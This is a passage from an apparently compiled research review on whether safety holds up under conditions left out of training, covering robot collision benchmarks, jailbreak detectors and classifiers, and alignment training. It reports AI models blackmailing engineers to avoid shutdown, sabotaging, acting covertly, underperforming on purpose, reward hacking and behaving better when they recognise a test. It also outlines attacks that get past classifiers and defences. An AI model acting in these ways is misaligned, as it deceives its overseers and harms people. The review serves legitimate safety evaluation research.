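| Awomo-0.5, one mirror | 60.8% | 23.3% | 15.8% | 37.5 | 7.5 |
| Awomo-0.5, two mirrors | 60.8% | 39.2% | 6.7% | 21.7 | 32.5 |

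With one mirror, a plain panel in the same place would have caused most of the drop in success. Reflections mattered much more with two mirrors. The mirrored tabletop is a better test of reflections because it adds no obstacle. The success rate of the policy Rex-M1 Preview fell from 66.7% to 4.2% on that table. Liu and colleagues did not test an unfamiliar tabletop without reflections, so some of that loss could come from the table's new appearance. However, in three grasping tasks, another policy, VPP2, closed its gripper on nothing and lifted in 95.6% of episodes on the mirrored table and never on the ordinary one, which suggests that reflections were a cause.

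The problem also occurred on a real robot, where π₀.₅ succeeded in 77.5% of 40 trials without a mirror, 52.5% with an upright mirror and 27.5% on a mirrored table.

Reflections fit an existing category in a taxonomy like that of Gao and colleagues, because a mirrored table changes the images. Earlier suites left reflections out because no designer had thought of them. A method could therefore have done well on every visual axis in LIBERO-Plus without anyone learning how it handles a shiny table.

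### Task success and safety

All the results so far concern whether the robot finished its task. A robot that knocks a glass off the table while putting the apple on the plate still counts as successful.

*RoboPRO* (Li, Eret and colleagues, 2026) measures harm more directly, in 80 simulated household tasks for a two-armed robot. It counts a collision as hazardous if the robot moves an object that isn't part of the task by more than 1 centimetre, tilts it by more than 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees), or presses on furniture with a sustained force of more than 10 newtons. It reports the share of episodes in which the robot completes the task without a hazardous collision.

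In cluttered scenes, π₀.₅ completed 61% of its tasks, but only 48% without hazardous contact. Clutter lowered its success rate by 9 points and raised its collision rate from 12% to 32%. Many collisions happened in failed episodes, especially in tasks with several steps. In those tasks, π₀.₅ had a hazardous collision in 32% of episodes, and about 23 of those 32 points came from failures. Checking only successful episodes would therefore miss most of the collisions.

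The training data included clutter, but Li and colleagues also tested perturbations it did not include. These were unfamiliar objects and surfaces, blurred or shifted images, new lighting, and instructions reworded in harder ways than the simple paraphrases used in training. The table shows the normal rates and the changes in percentage points, averaged over 12 tasks in tidy and cluttered scenes.

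| Model | Measure | Normal rate | New objects and surfaces | Altered images | Harder instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | success | 41% | 0 | +3 | −8 |
| X-VLA | collisions | 26% | −1 | +4 | +1 |
| π₀ | success | 50% | −1 | +3 | −6 |
| π₀ | collisions | 27% | +5 | +1 | +5 |
| π₀.₅ | success | 65% | 0 | +4 | −7 |
| π₀.₅ | collisions | 24% | +3 | 0 | +5 |

With unfamiliar objects, π₀ succeeded almost as often as before, but its rate of hazardous collisions rose from 27% to 32% of episodes. With altered images, X-VLA succeeded more often but also collided more often. Measuring only success would have revealed little wrong in either case. This evidence is only suggestive, because the normal rates seem to be based on 480 episodes per model, which leaves a margin of error of about 4 points. The image changes were also mild. Success rose under all of them, so they left no room to measure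 a gain in success.

RoboPRO includes an experiment that withheld clutter from training. Li and colleagues trained one copy of π₀.₅ only on tidy scenes and another only on cluttered ones, each with 8,000 demonstrations from a motion planner that avoids collisions. In cluttered tests, the copy trained on tidy scenes succeeded 23.8% of the time and succeeded without hazardous contact 15.8% of the time. The corresponding rates for the copy trained on cluttered scenes were 55.4% and 38.3%.

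Training on clutter therefore more than doubled the rate of safe success. But hazardous contact still occurred in 31% of the successful episodes, compared with 34% for the copy that had never trained on clutter. The training mostly made the robot better at finishing the task, and there is little sign that it made the successful runs safer.

*LIBERO-Safety* (2026), a benchmark for physical safety and sensible interpretation of instructions, also found that more varied training data made robots safer but did not solve the problem. Its training data contain only safe demonstrations, which the paper lists as a limitation.

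### Methods designed for safety

Dedicated safety methods do more than add varied demonstrations. In Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, the method provokes a wide range of unsafe behaviour in training and then uses reinforcement learning with a limit on safety costs. In its basic form, such training looks for a policy π that satisfies

maximise J(π), subject to C(π) ≤ b

J(π) is the expected reward for doing the task, C(π) is the expected total cost of unsafe events, and b is the highest cost the designers will accept. A common way to solve this is to maximise J(π) − λ(C(π) − b), raising the penalty λ while C(π) exceeds b.

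C(π) is an average over the situations that occur in training, so a policy can stay within the limit there and exceed it on a withheld axis, such as when someone moves the camera. Zhang and colleagues do report that the safer behaviour carried over to perturbations outside the training distribution. This is the right kind of test, although the result is most informative when broken down by axis and compared with the untreated policy's cost on the same axis.

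*ShieldVLA* replaces the single penalty with a learned estimate of whether the robot can still avoid an unsafe event from its current state. Training rewards progress on the task if it can, and recovery if the robot is close to danger. Across five benchmarks, the method reduced the total safety cost by an average of 57% compared with SafeVLA and raised the success rate by 13 points. This average doesn't show how much of the improvement would remain on an axis withheld from training. The estimate of danger comes from camera images, so a change that causes the policy to make mistakes could also make the estimate inaccurate.

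*SafeDojo* (2026) trains against safety costs predicted by a video model, which forecasts what the cameras will show after a given action. A latent fault would be difficult for this approach because the arm would no longer move as the model predicts.

*VLSA* (2025) adds a separate safety layer that checks actions as the robot runs. The paper argues that reinforcement learning usually treats safety as a soft goal that the policy can trade against reward, whereas an explicit constraint enforces a boundary. Such a layer should transfer well to some withheld axes. For example, if it has the correct position of a vase, it can block a movement towards the vase however strangely the instruction is worded.

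Its protection still depends on the arm moving as commanded. Suppose the layer approves a 10-centimetre movement parallel to a row of glasses 4 centimetres away. The hand may drift towards the glasses by 10 × sin 25°, or about 4.2 centimetres, and hit them under the most severe action-frame rotation in LIBERO-RIG, which is 25 degrees. A layer that measured the hand's true position often enough could stop it in time. A wider safety margin would also help, but it would block more harmless movements. Tests of safety layers should therefore withhold latent faults as well as visual ones.

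Researchers seldom report safety outcomes on withheld axes. Of the six perturbation benchmarks discussed above, LIBERO-RIG, LIBERO-Plus, LIBERO-MOR and *Beyond Single-Axis Testing* score only task success. The mirror study also records contact with the mirrors, but not harm to other objects. Only RoboPRO measures hazardous contact under perturbations left out of training, and it tests ordinary policies but no dedicated safety method. A natural next experiment would be to run SafeVLA and its starting model on the LIBERO-RIG faults and count hazardous contacts as RoboPRO does.

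## Do defences against harmful requests hold against attack families left out of training?

A defence trained on some attack families often works on a withheld family if the new attacks leave the same signs as the old ones, and often fails otherwise. Attacks designed against a particular defence are a much harder test, and in 2025 researchers who designed such attacks got past all 12 defences they tried. Most of these studies count the harmful requests that get through, so they measure safety more directly than most robot benchmarks do.

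### Leaving out one family at a time

The usual test applies the rotating design to attack families:

1. Researchers collect known attacks and sort them into families by technique.
2. They set one family aside and train the defence on the others, along with harmless requests.
3. They test the defence on the missing family and on new harmless requests.
4. They record how many attacks it missed and how many harmless requests it blocked.
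5. They repeat the process until each family has had its turn.

Suppose a defence is trained on every attack family except k. Let m(k) be the share of attacks in family k that get past it, and f(k) the share of harmless requests it blocks. Readers need both numbers, because a defence that blocks every request has m(k) = 0 for every family.

*On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) tests detectors that look for attacks on AI agents in low-level records of a computer's activity. It splits the data in two ways. An ordinary five-way split puts every kind of attack in both training and test, so it measures how well a detector detects kinds of attack it has trained on. A seven-way split removes one whole attack family from training at a time, along with the harmless sessions recorded on the same machines. If those sessions stayed, the remaining training examples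 from those machines could be mostly harmless, and a detector could learn that anything on them is safe.

A small experiment with a policy classifier shows why this precaution matters. The classifier sorted 40 difficult cases, including harmful and harmless requests in several languages. It got every case right when all the groups of cases were in training, but it let through 80% of the harmful multilingual requests when that group was left out.

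The classifier probably used language itself as a clue. With either the multilingual attacks or the harmless multilingual requests withheld, nearly all the foreign-language cases left in training would have had the same label. This would explain why the classifier blocked every harmless multilingual request when that group was withheld, which it would not have done if it had only learned to recognise attacks in English. The 80% is therefore partly a result of how the test withheld the data, and it is very rough because there were so few cases.

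### A detector with almost perfect recall

Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026) report the best result from such a test in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*. Their detector, AdvGuard, detects attempts to extract a chatbot's system prompt, the hidden instructions that a developer gives the model. They left each of four attack families out of training in turn. AdvGuard detected 99.98% of attacks on average and never less than 99.90%, with no false alarms.

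AdvGuard first uses a text classifier to score each request by itself. If the request passes, the system links it to the most similar earlier request in the session, as long as the two are similar enough. A statistical test then picks out groups of linked requests whose total similarity is unusually high, and a neural network decides whether each group is an attack. The network receives the strength and arrangement of the links between requests, but not their text.

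All four families pursue the same goal by sending many related requests, so leaving one out of training removes little that the network needs. The statistical test is not trained on attacks, yet its recall was 99.7% to 99.9% when Nayan and colleagues mixed attacks into ordinary conversations. The neural network mainly reduced false alarms, for example from 6.7% to 3.2% in one set of conversations. When the team used only the text of each request, recall was 69%.

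This is good evidence that AdvGuard can detect new attacks that work by repeated probing, but weak evidence about attacks that succeed in one request. The study excludes attackers who spread their requests over several accounts.

The absence of false alarms is also less reassuring than it looks, because half of the test cases were attacks. In real traffic, attacks are much rarer. If p is the share of requests that are attacks, r is the recall and f is the false-alarm rate, then the share of alarms that are false is

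f(1 − p) / [f(1 − p) + rp]

In one test where one request in ten was an attack, AdvGuard caught 98% of the attacks and flagged 3.4% of the harmless requests, so about 24% of its alarms were false. If one request in a thousand were an attack, the same rates would make 97% of its alarms false.

### Probes that transferred poorly

An older study had much less success. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) made 10,800 jailbreak attempts using 35 techniques. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on five open models to predict which attempts would succeed. On techniques included in training, the best probes were right more than 80% of the time for three of the models and at least 70% for the other two.

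Kirch and colleagues then withheld each of the ten most successful techniques in turn. Average accuracy was usually below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing. Results were consistently better for one model, made by Mistral.

These probes had a harder task than AdvGuard. They had to distinguish successful jailbreaks from failed ones, so detecting an attack was not enough. The techniques also varied much more, from altered spelling to long lists of examples. For the two models where accuracy started only a little above 70%, a score below 70% may be a small drop. The results worse than guessing are more informative because they suggest that some features associated with success for one technique were associated with failure for another. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks work through different internal mechanisms.

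Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, found more in common between attacks on models that accept both images and text. They averaged a model's internal activity over successful jailbreaks and over refused requests. Call these averages μ_jail and μ_ref. The direction from one to the other is

d = (μ_jail − μ_ref) / ‖μ_jail − μ_ref‖

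The researchers calculated the direction d from a single dataset, then measured how far adding an image to a request moved the model's activity along d. On other datasets and other types of attack, successful jailbreaks moved the activity farther on average than refused ones did, and harmless inputs hardly moved it.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. All the attacks that Wei and colleagues examined used an image, and jailbreaks that add an image may well share a mechanism even if jailbreaks in general do not. One of the "other" attack types came from the same source as the data used to calculate d. Finding a difference between averages is also easier than correctly predicting each attempt.

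### How new is an unseen attack?

Test attacks can be new and still closely resemble the training data. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) tests its defence on 100 jailbreaks and 100 harmless prompts that it describes as distinct from the training data. But the training and test jailbreaks come from the same public collection, so the result applies to new examples from a familiar source. The paper leaves attacks generated by optimisation algorithms to future work.

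A detector could also score well on a family of attacks by recognising the request rather than the technique. This could happen with one of the 12 published jailbreak families that *Beyond AUROC* (2026) uses to test detectors, because every prompt in it makes the same underlying request and differs mainly in the text added at the end. The researchers therefore combined the technique with 850 different requests, and also tested those requests without the added text. Three of the 12 families use the same kind of persuasive rewording and differ in which model wrote the prompts, so a leave-one-family-out test using this list should withhold those three together.

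One way to avoid the problem is to train without attacks. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) presents a detector that doesn't rely on data from particular attacks, so every family in the test is new to it. Its AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless input, averaged 0.97 to 0.98 on three models. These scores are high, but they don't measure how many false alarms the detector would raise at the threshold a company used. The harmless inputs also came from a different collection than the attacks, so some of the score may reflect differences between the collections.

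*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) separates familiar attacks from altered ones more clearly. In its approach, the developer watches for new jailbreaks and updates the defence after seeing a few examples, rather than expecting it to anticipate every technique. The benchmark has six attack strategies, each with a standard form and an altered variant. For instance, one strategy encodes requests, and its variant uses a different code.

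In their best method, a language model takes one example of each strategy and writes about 1,000 imitations. The team then trains a classifier on the imitations and on harmless requests to screen what users send. This cut the attack success rate by 99.6% for the standard forms and 93.6% for the variants, while refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly. Attacks succeeded about 12% of the time without the imitations and about 1.3% of the time with all of them. Another method, which filters requests by text patterns, also did well on the standard forms but lost much more of its benefit on the variants.

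The 93.6% covers only variants of known strategies, because the classifier had trained on all six. Some variants also borrowed techniques from other strategies in training. One added misspellings, random characters and translated words, which another strategy already used in its standard form. Peng and colleagues did not test any strategy that was absent from training.

| Study | What the test withheld | What training still included | Result |
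|---|---|---|---|
| Nayan and colleagues | One of four programs for extracting system prompts | Three programs with the same goal that also send many related requests | 99.98% average recall |
| Kirch and colleagues | One of ten jailbreak techniques | The same harmful requests in other techniques | Usually below 70% accuracy |
| Small policy classifier | Harmful multilingual requests | Harmless multilingual requests and other harmful ones | 80% of the withheld requests got through |
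| Peng and colleagues | Altered variants of six strategies | The standard form of each strategy | 93.6% fewer successful attacks |

### Gaps in safety training

Safety training has had the same difficulty with unfamiliar kinds of request, and language is one of the best-known examples. Luo and Han tested the multilingual attack MultiJail with up to 36 attempts per goal. On GPT-3.5, it succeeded for 95% of the goals, compared with 63% for plain requests given the same number of attempts. On Llama 3, the figures were 88% and 26%.

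The gap had disappeared in two later models. MultiJail succeeded for none of the goals on GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4, while plain requests succeeded for 8% and 6%. Developers may have added more languages to their safety training, in which case language is no longer a kind of variation left out of training. The most effective disguise in the study still succeeded for 98% of the goals on GPT-4o and 60% on Claude Sonnet 4. Newer models have since replaced both, so these figures are more useful as evidence that fixing one weakness can leave others than as a measure of current models.

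They also depend on the number of attempts, because Luo and Han count a goal as reached if any attempt succeeds. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker with 36 attempts would succeed for

1 − 0.95³⁶ ≈ 84%

of the goals. A study that reported the average success per attempt would give 5% for the same attack. Readers can't compare success rates from two studies without knowing which measure each one used.

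Adding an image can also weaken safety training. Wei and colleagues report that attaching a blank image to harmful text raised the jailbreak success rate of LLaVA-1.5-7B by 28%. That model is small and old, and a better example from 2026 is the gap between chat and tool use that Gupta and colleagues found in all five models they tested.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Developers can also add separate classifiers that screen a model's inputs and outputs. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system at the AI company Anthropic. The method starts with written rules about permitted and forbidden content, including rules about chemical weapons. A language model uses the rules to write training examples. Other programs then translate and paraphrase these examples and combine them with known jailbreak techniques.

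With these classifiers, the system refused more than 95% of a set of held-out jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without them. Refusals in ordinary use rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the model took about 24% more computation. The training covered many languages, wordings and techniques, so the 95% figure doesn't show how much of the protection would remain against a technique unlike any in the training.

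Sharma and colleagues also paid people to attack an earlier prototype. The participants spent more than 3,000 hours looking for a *universal jailbreak*, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to most of the dangerous questions in a field. Nobody found one, but the prototype refused far more harmless requests than the later version did.

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported two kinds of attack that got past this generation of classifiers. One scatters a harmful request through a longer text, and the other makes the answer look harmless unless the reader also sees the question. The original team had anticipated part of this by training the input classifier to block attempts to set up a coded conversation, but training on that kind of variation did not cover all the ways an attacker could use it.

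The new design judges each answer together with the question. Human attackers who tested it found fewer serious vulnerabilities per query. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as serious if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

| System | Queries by attackers | Serious vulnerabilities | Refusals in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
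| Classifier that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Cheaper two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

At the previous generation's rate, attackers would have found about four vulnerabilities in the final version instead of one. A difference that small could be due to chance, and the questions and payments also changed between some of the tests. But all three newer systems had lower rates, which makes a real improvement more likely. The final version also costs far less to run than the other two new designs.

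Attacks that get past a classifier can make the model's answers worse. Under two attacks that break up the request and disguise the answer, Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a difficult science test fell from 74% to 49% with one and 32% with the other. This loss of accuracy offers some protection, but the difference between the two attacks suggests that a better one might reduce accuracy less.

Cunningham and colleagues also tested parts of the system on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from human attackers, none of whom had exchanges in the training data. Withholding people instead of techniques is a sensible way to keep near-copies of one person's attempts from appearing in both training and test data, but two people can still discover the same technique. The team used these exchanges to choose how much weight to give each classifier in a combination, so they are not a clean test of that combination.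 This seems to matter little, because equal weights did almost as well.

### When the attacker chooses the axis

The main objection to any test that uses a fixed set of withheld attacks is that a real attacker isn't limited to that set. An adaptive attacker can examine the finished defence and look for whatever it handles badly. Testing on a withheld family may therefore measure transfer quite accurately but provide little evidence about security.

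Suppose a defence misses 1%, 2%, 5% and 40% of the attacks in four withheld families. These numbers are invented. The average is 12%, but an attacker who discovers the weakness will use the last family and succeed 40% of the time. In general, if p_k is the share of real attempts that belong to family k, then

unadapted attackers succeed at the rate Σ p_k m(k)

an attacker who picks the best known family succeeds at the rate max m(k)

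Even the maximum can be too low, since an attacker can also invent a technique that belongs to none of the families.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. In the new tests, a program or a person repeatedly proposed an attack, observed how the defence responded, and used the result to improve the next attempt. Against most of the defences, more than 90% of the attacks succeeded.

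Three of these defences involved training models on example attacks in the hope that the protection would extend to new ones. One of them, MetaSecAlign, let through 2% of the attacks in a fixed benchmark and 96% of the adaptive ones. The adaptive attacks succeeded every time against the other two. Nasr and colleagues compare this with image recognition, where training on a fixed set of perturbations also failed against attackers who adapted. Generating new attacks during training has worked better there, though only against the types of attack generated.

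Separate detectors did little better. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% against the fourth.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power, and when testing detectors they also gave the attack program the detector's confidence score, which an outsider may not have. They wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort that would take. But attacks did not always need inside information. The defence MELON runs the model a second time without the user's request and checks whether it makes the same tool calls. Attacks designed without knowledge of MELON succeeded 76% of the time, and those designed with full knowledge succeeded 95% of the time. In a separate competition with more than 500 participants, people found successful attacks in every case tested, even with limited information.

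AdvGuard has undergone only a milder version of this test. Nayan and colleagues placed it in front of models attacked by two programs that revise their requests based on the responses they get. The programs recovered 73% to 95% of the system prompts exactly when the models had no defence, and at most 1% when AdvGuard was in place. But both programs existed before AdvGuard, and nobody had redesigned them to evade its detection method.

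The Constitutional Classifiers have had a stronger test, since people attacked the working system and could adapt their approach. The low number of successes isn't directly comparable with the results for the 12 defences, because an attack had to work on most of eight questions to count as a serious vulnerability, while the study of those defences counted success on individual tasks. Experts outside the payment programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, with substantial effort and automated tools.

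The best reply to the objection is that many attackers don't adapt. Some people copy a jailbreak they found online, try it a few times and give up. For them, the relevant figure is the average across attack families, weighted by how often people use each one. Results on withheld families help to estimate that figure for techniques the developer has not yet seen. Nasr and colleagues accept a version of this point, since they consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attempts as one part of a larger defence.

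The value of this protection depends on how much harm one successful attack can do. Peng and colleagues make a similar point about responding quickly to new jailbreaks. If an attacker needs many successful exchanges to cause serious harm, the developer has time to notice and repair the weakness, but blocking most attempts may not be enough when a single answer can cause that harm.

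## Does alignment training carry over to situations unlike those trained on?

Alignment training can improve a language model's behaviour in situations that look quite different from the training data. In the clearest example, a model trained to advise people about ethical dilemmas almost stopped choosing blackmail and sabotage in simulated workplaces. But developers have mostly used tests they built themselves, and models often recognise these as tests. Researchers also kept finding new kinds of misbehaviour in models that had passed the original tests.

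In these tests, the model can act harmfully without a user asking it to. It usually has an ordinary job, such as handling a company's email, and takes a harmful action to protect its goal or itself.

### Good behaviour in chat, bad behaviour with tools

In 2025, Anthropic tested models from several companies in fictional dilemmas where the models could act through tools. Some models, including Anthropic's Claude 4 family, blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down.

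Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trace the problem to how Anthropic trained Claude 4. Nearly all the examples of good behaviour were chat conversations without tools, which had been enough for models that people mainly used for chat. Tool use was much like an axis of variation withheld from safety training, although nobody had left it out on purpose.

The team thinks it unlikely that some other part of training accidentally encouraged the behaviour, because further reinforcement learning made their experimental models behave better. They think a model without relevant safety training instead falls back on what it learned from internet text, which includes a lot of fiction about dangerous AI. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

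Good behaviour learned in chat is likely to carry over only partly to tool use, because several conditions change at once. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, point out that an agent receives long streams of mixed information instead of a short question, and that it acts instead of answering. It also has to deal with the results of its earlier actions, and the software around it gives it memory and prompts it to plan.

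*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) tested four models that had already had ordinary safety training. All four scored poorly on safety when using tools, even though nobody was trying to misuse the models. Training on safe tool use greatly improved their scores, and 84% of that gain remained after another round of training for helpfulness. So training seems able to fix this gap, at least when it covers tool use directly.

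### Training near the test and far from it

Kutasov and colleagues wanted to know whether training could stop a model from misbehaving in situations the training didn't cover. They used three *honeypots*, scenarios that give a model a tempting opportunity to misbehave, in this case by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option in 22% of runs on average. Its pretraining ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so the model could not have read about that scenario.

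The team first trained the model on scenarios much like the test. Claude generated tens of thousands of situations in which an AI had a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. The researchers kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI declined the unethical option. Training on these lowered the rate only to 15%.

The reasons given in the examples mattered more. The team generated new responses using extra instructions, such as to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to be open about uncertainty, and then deleted those instructions before training. The AI refused to misbehave in both sets of examples, but in the new set it more often explained its refusal in terms of ethics and values. Training on the new set lowered the rate to about 3%.

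The other approach used training data that was much less like the test. In the "difficult advice" data, a user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice, with no tools and nothing of its own at stake. In one example, a security architect for a power grid wonders whether to let automated defences do more without human approval. The model declines to pick a threshold, explains why people should make that decision, and suggests ways to speed up the approval process.

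| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text (tokens) | Harmful choices in the honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, harmful option declined | about 30 million | 15% |
| Scenarios like the test, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More scenarios like the test, with ethical reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

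The advice data matched the largest near-test set with about one twenty-eighth as many tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes).

In the last step of preparing the advice data, Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's *constitution*, a document that sets out how Claude should think and behave. When the team skipped this step, the rate was 19%, barely better than with no extra training, so the data's distance from the test does not explain the success. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the principles behind good behaviour can work better than demonstrating the behaviour alone. The results support this, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of the reasoning, because rewriting a response can improve it in several ways at once.

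Other unusual kinds of training also helped. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut one experimental model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories were not about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. In another experiment, the team added descriptions of tools to training conversations in which users made harmful requests. The tools were never useful for the request, but scores on the honeypots improved faster when their descriptions were included.

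### Both tests came from the developer

Kutasov and colleagues also ran a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour. Training on scenarios like the honeypots nearly eliminated misbehaviour in the honeypots but did not reduce misalignment on the broader assessment. The model trained on advice did best in the assessment's overall category for misaligned behaviour. This is the most important comparison in the study, because the two methods would look equally good if judged only by their honeypot scores.

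Anthropic trained two of its released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on scenarios like the honeypots. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and the Claude 4.6 models, which were not trained on such scenarios.

The advice data were less independent of the honeypots than they appear. The team generated the scenarios by first giving a model a summary of the behaviour that worried them, an AI's willingness to take extreme action to advance its own interests. The advice data therefore left out the test's setting but addressed the same failing. The team also compared many datasets by their honeypot scores, which is a form of tuning on the withheld test and can exaggerate a method's benefit. A drop from 22% to 1% is too large for selection alone to explain, but the automated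 assessment is better evidence of broad improvement, provided the team did not also use it to choose datasets.

Anthropic created both tests as well as the training data and the constitution, so any kind of misbehaviour the company has overlooked could be missing from all of them. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges more generally that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on tests someone built.

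Some evidence of transfer comes from outside Anthropic. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) trains three small models to make an explicit decision about safety as they use tools. On benchmarks unlike the training data, the training reduced harmful behaviour by up to 50% without making the models worse at harmless tasks. However, the training already involved tools, so the models had to generalise less than they would from giving advice to resisting blackmail.

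### How training near a test weakens it

Kutasov and colleagues warn that training close to a test is risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general. An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that half of a company's candidate models have a broad tendency to misbehave. A honeypot test catches 90% of these models and wrongly fails 5% of the others. The chance that a model has the tendency even though it passed is

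(0.5 × 0.10) / (0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 10%

Now suppose that the company trains every model on similar honeypots, which removes the tested behaviour and leaves the broader tendency in place. The test might then catch only 10% of the models that have the tendency. For a model that passes, the chance becomes

(0.5 × 0.90) / (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 49%

The chance was 50% before the test, so a pass provides almost no evidence. The company would also have lost its warning of a problem, since nearly all the models would pass.

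Training on the test makes more sense when the tested behaviour is the whole problem. Kutasov and colleagues consider it reasonable for a narrow weakness, such as a particular jailbreak. They regard blackmail as a symptom of something broader, so they stopped training on the honeypots and kept them as a test.

### The anti-scheming study

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published a study with many more tests. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al.) examines *scheming*, or secretly pursuing goals that the developer did not intend. Scheming is hard to measure directly, so the researchers counted *covert actions*, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test.

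The study used deliberative alignment, which trains a model to recall written safety rules and reason about them before it responds. The rules in this case forbade covert actions and strategic deception. The models learned from examples of such reasoning and then through reinforcement learning. Like the advice data, this training taught reasons along with actions.

Schoen and colleagues then tested o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, on 26 evaluations that differed from the training data and included more than 180 environments. Its rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%, which is strong evidence that the training carried over to other tests. But at that rate, an agent would still act covertly about four times in a thousand such situations, and the researchers found more covert actions when they searched for them.

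### When the model recognises the test

The 26 evaluations differed in many ways, but all of them were tests. Suppose one model has learned never to act covertly, and another has learned to avoid acting covertly only when the situation looks like a test. If the second model recognises every test, the two will get identical scores on all of the evaluations, and adding more evaluations of the same kind will not distinguish them.

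The models in the anti-scheming study often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, explains in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) that covert behaviour increased when researchers removed a model's awareness of the test and decreased when they added it. Schoen and colleagues therefore could not rule out that part of the improvement came from models recognising the tests.

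Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a similar problem. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that suppressing the model's internal representations of being in a test raised its blackmail rate on the original scenario from 0% to about 7%. Sonnet 4.5 is one of the two models that Anthropic trained on scenarios like the test, and its perfect score seems to have depended partly on recognising the situation. The suppression could also have disturbed the model in other ways, so the 7% is only a rough guide to how it would behave if it believed the scenario was real.

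A simple formula shows how recognition can hide a problem. Let q be the share of test runs that a model recognises as tests, m₁ its rate of misbehaviour when it recognises one, and m₂ its rate when it does not. The measured rate is

q × m₁ + (1 − q) × m₂

If a model recognises 90% of test runs as tests, never misbehaves in those and misbehaves in 7% of the rest, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 0.7%. In real work that never looked like a test, the rate would be 7%, ten times as high.

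Models can also learn to recognize alignment tests from training that isn't about safety. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) examined a stage of o3's training that aimed only to make the model more capable and contained no alignment scenarios. During that stage, the share of alignment tests in which o3 said it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. Reasoning about how a task is graded probably helps a model earn reward in many kinds of training.

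OpenAI then compared this version of o3 with the released one, which had ordinary safety training but not the anti-scheming training. In a scenario that tempts the model to falsify logs, misaligned actions fell from 95.2% in the released model to 0.7% in this version, and reasoning about graders or oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. In a scenario where a high score would prevent the model's release, however, deliberate underperformance rose from 1.7% to 10.8%, and reasoning about graders or oversight rose from 23.5% to 54.5%. Even the improvement in the log scenario is ambiguous, because OpenAI cannot yet tell whether the model stopped reasoning about oversight or only stopped writing such thoughts down.

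Recognizing a test does not always make a model look safer. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in comparable real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's true purpose raised its score substantially, and telling it a false purpose lowered it. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly.

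These findings are compatible with the earlier ones. The purpose of a blackmail honeypot is fairly obvious, so a model that recognises the test also identifies what the tester wants. When a warning message appears halfway through a long task, a model may infer that it is probably being tested and is expected to finish the task whatever the consequences. Researchers therefore need to know both whether a model recognises a test and what it infers the test is for.

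### A repair that worked only in chat

Alignment training sometimes has to undo bad habits that a model learned earlier in training. One source of such habits is *reward hacking*, or getting a high score without doing the task, for example by tampering with the checks on a piece of code. Anthropic studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., November 2025). According to the summary in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), a model that learned to hack rewards in coding tasks could then misbehave much more widely, in some tests pretending to be aligned or taking actions resembling sabotage.

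MacDiarmid and colleagues then applied standard training on human preferences. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young report that this made the model behave well in chat tests but not when it worked as an agent. Although the bad behaviour had spread from coding to other situations, the training corrected it only in situations similar to the training data. A developer who tested only in chat would have thought the problem was gone.

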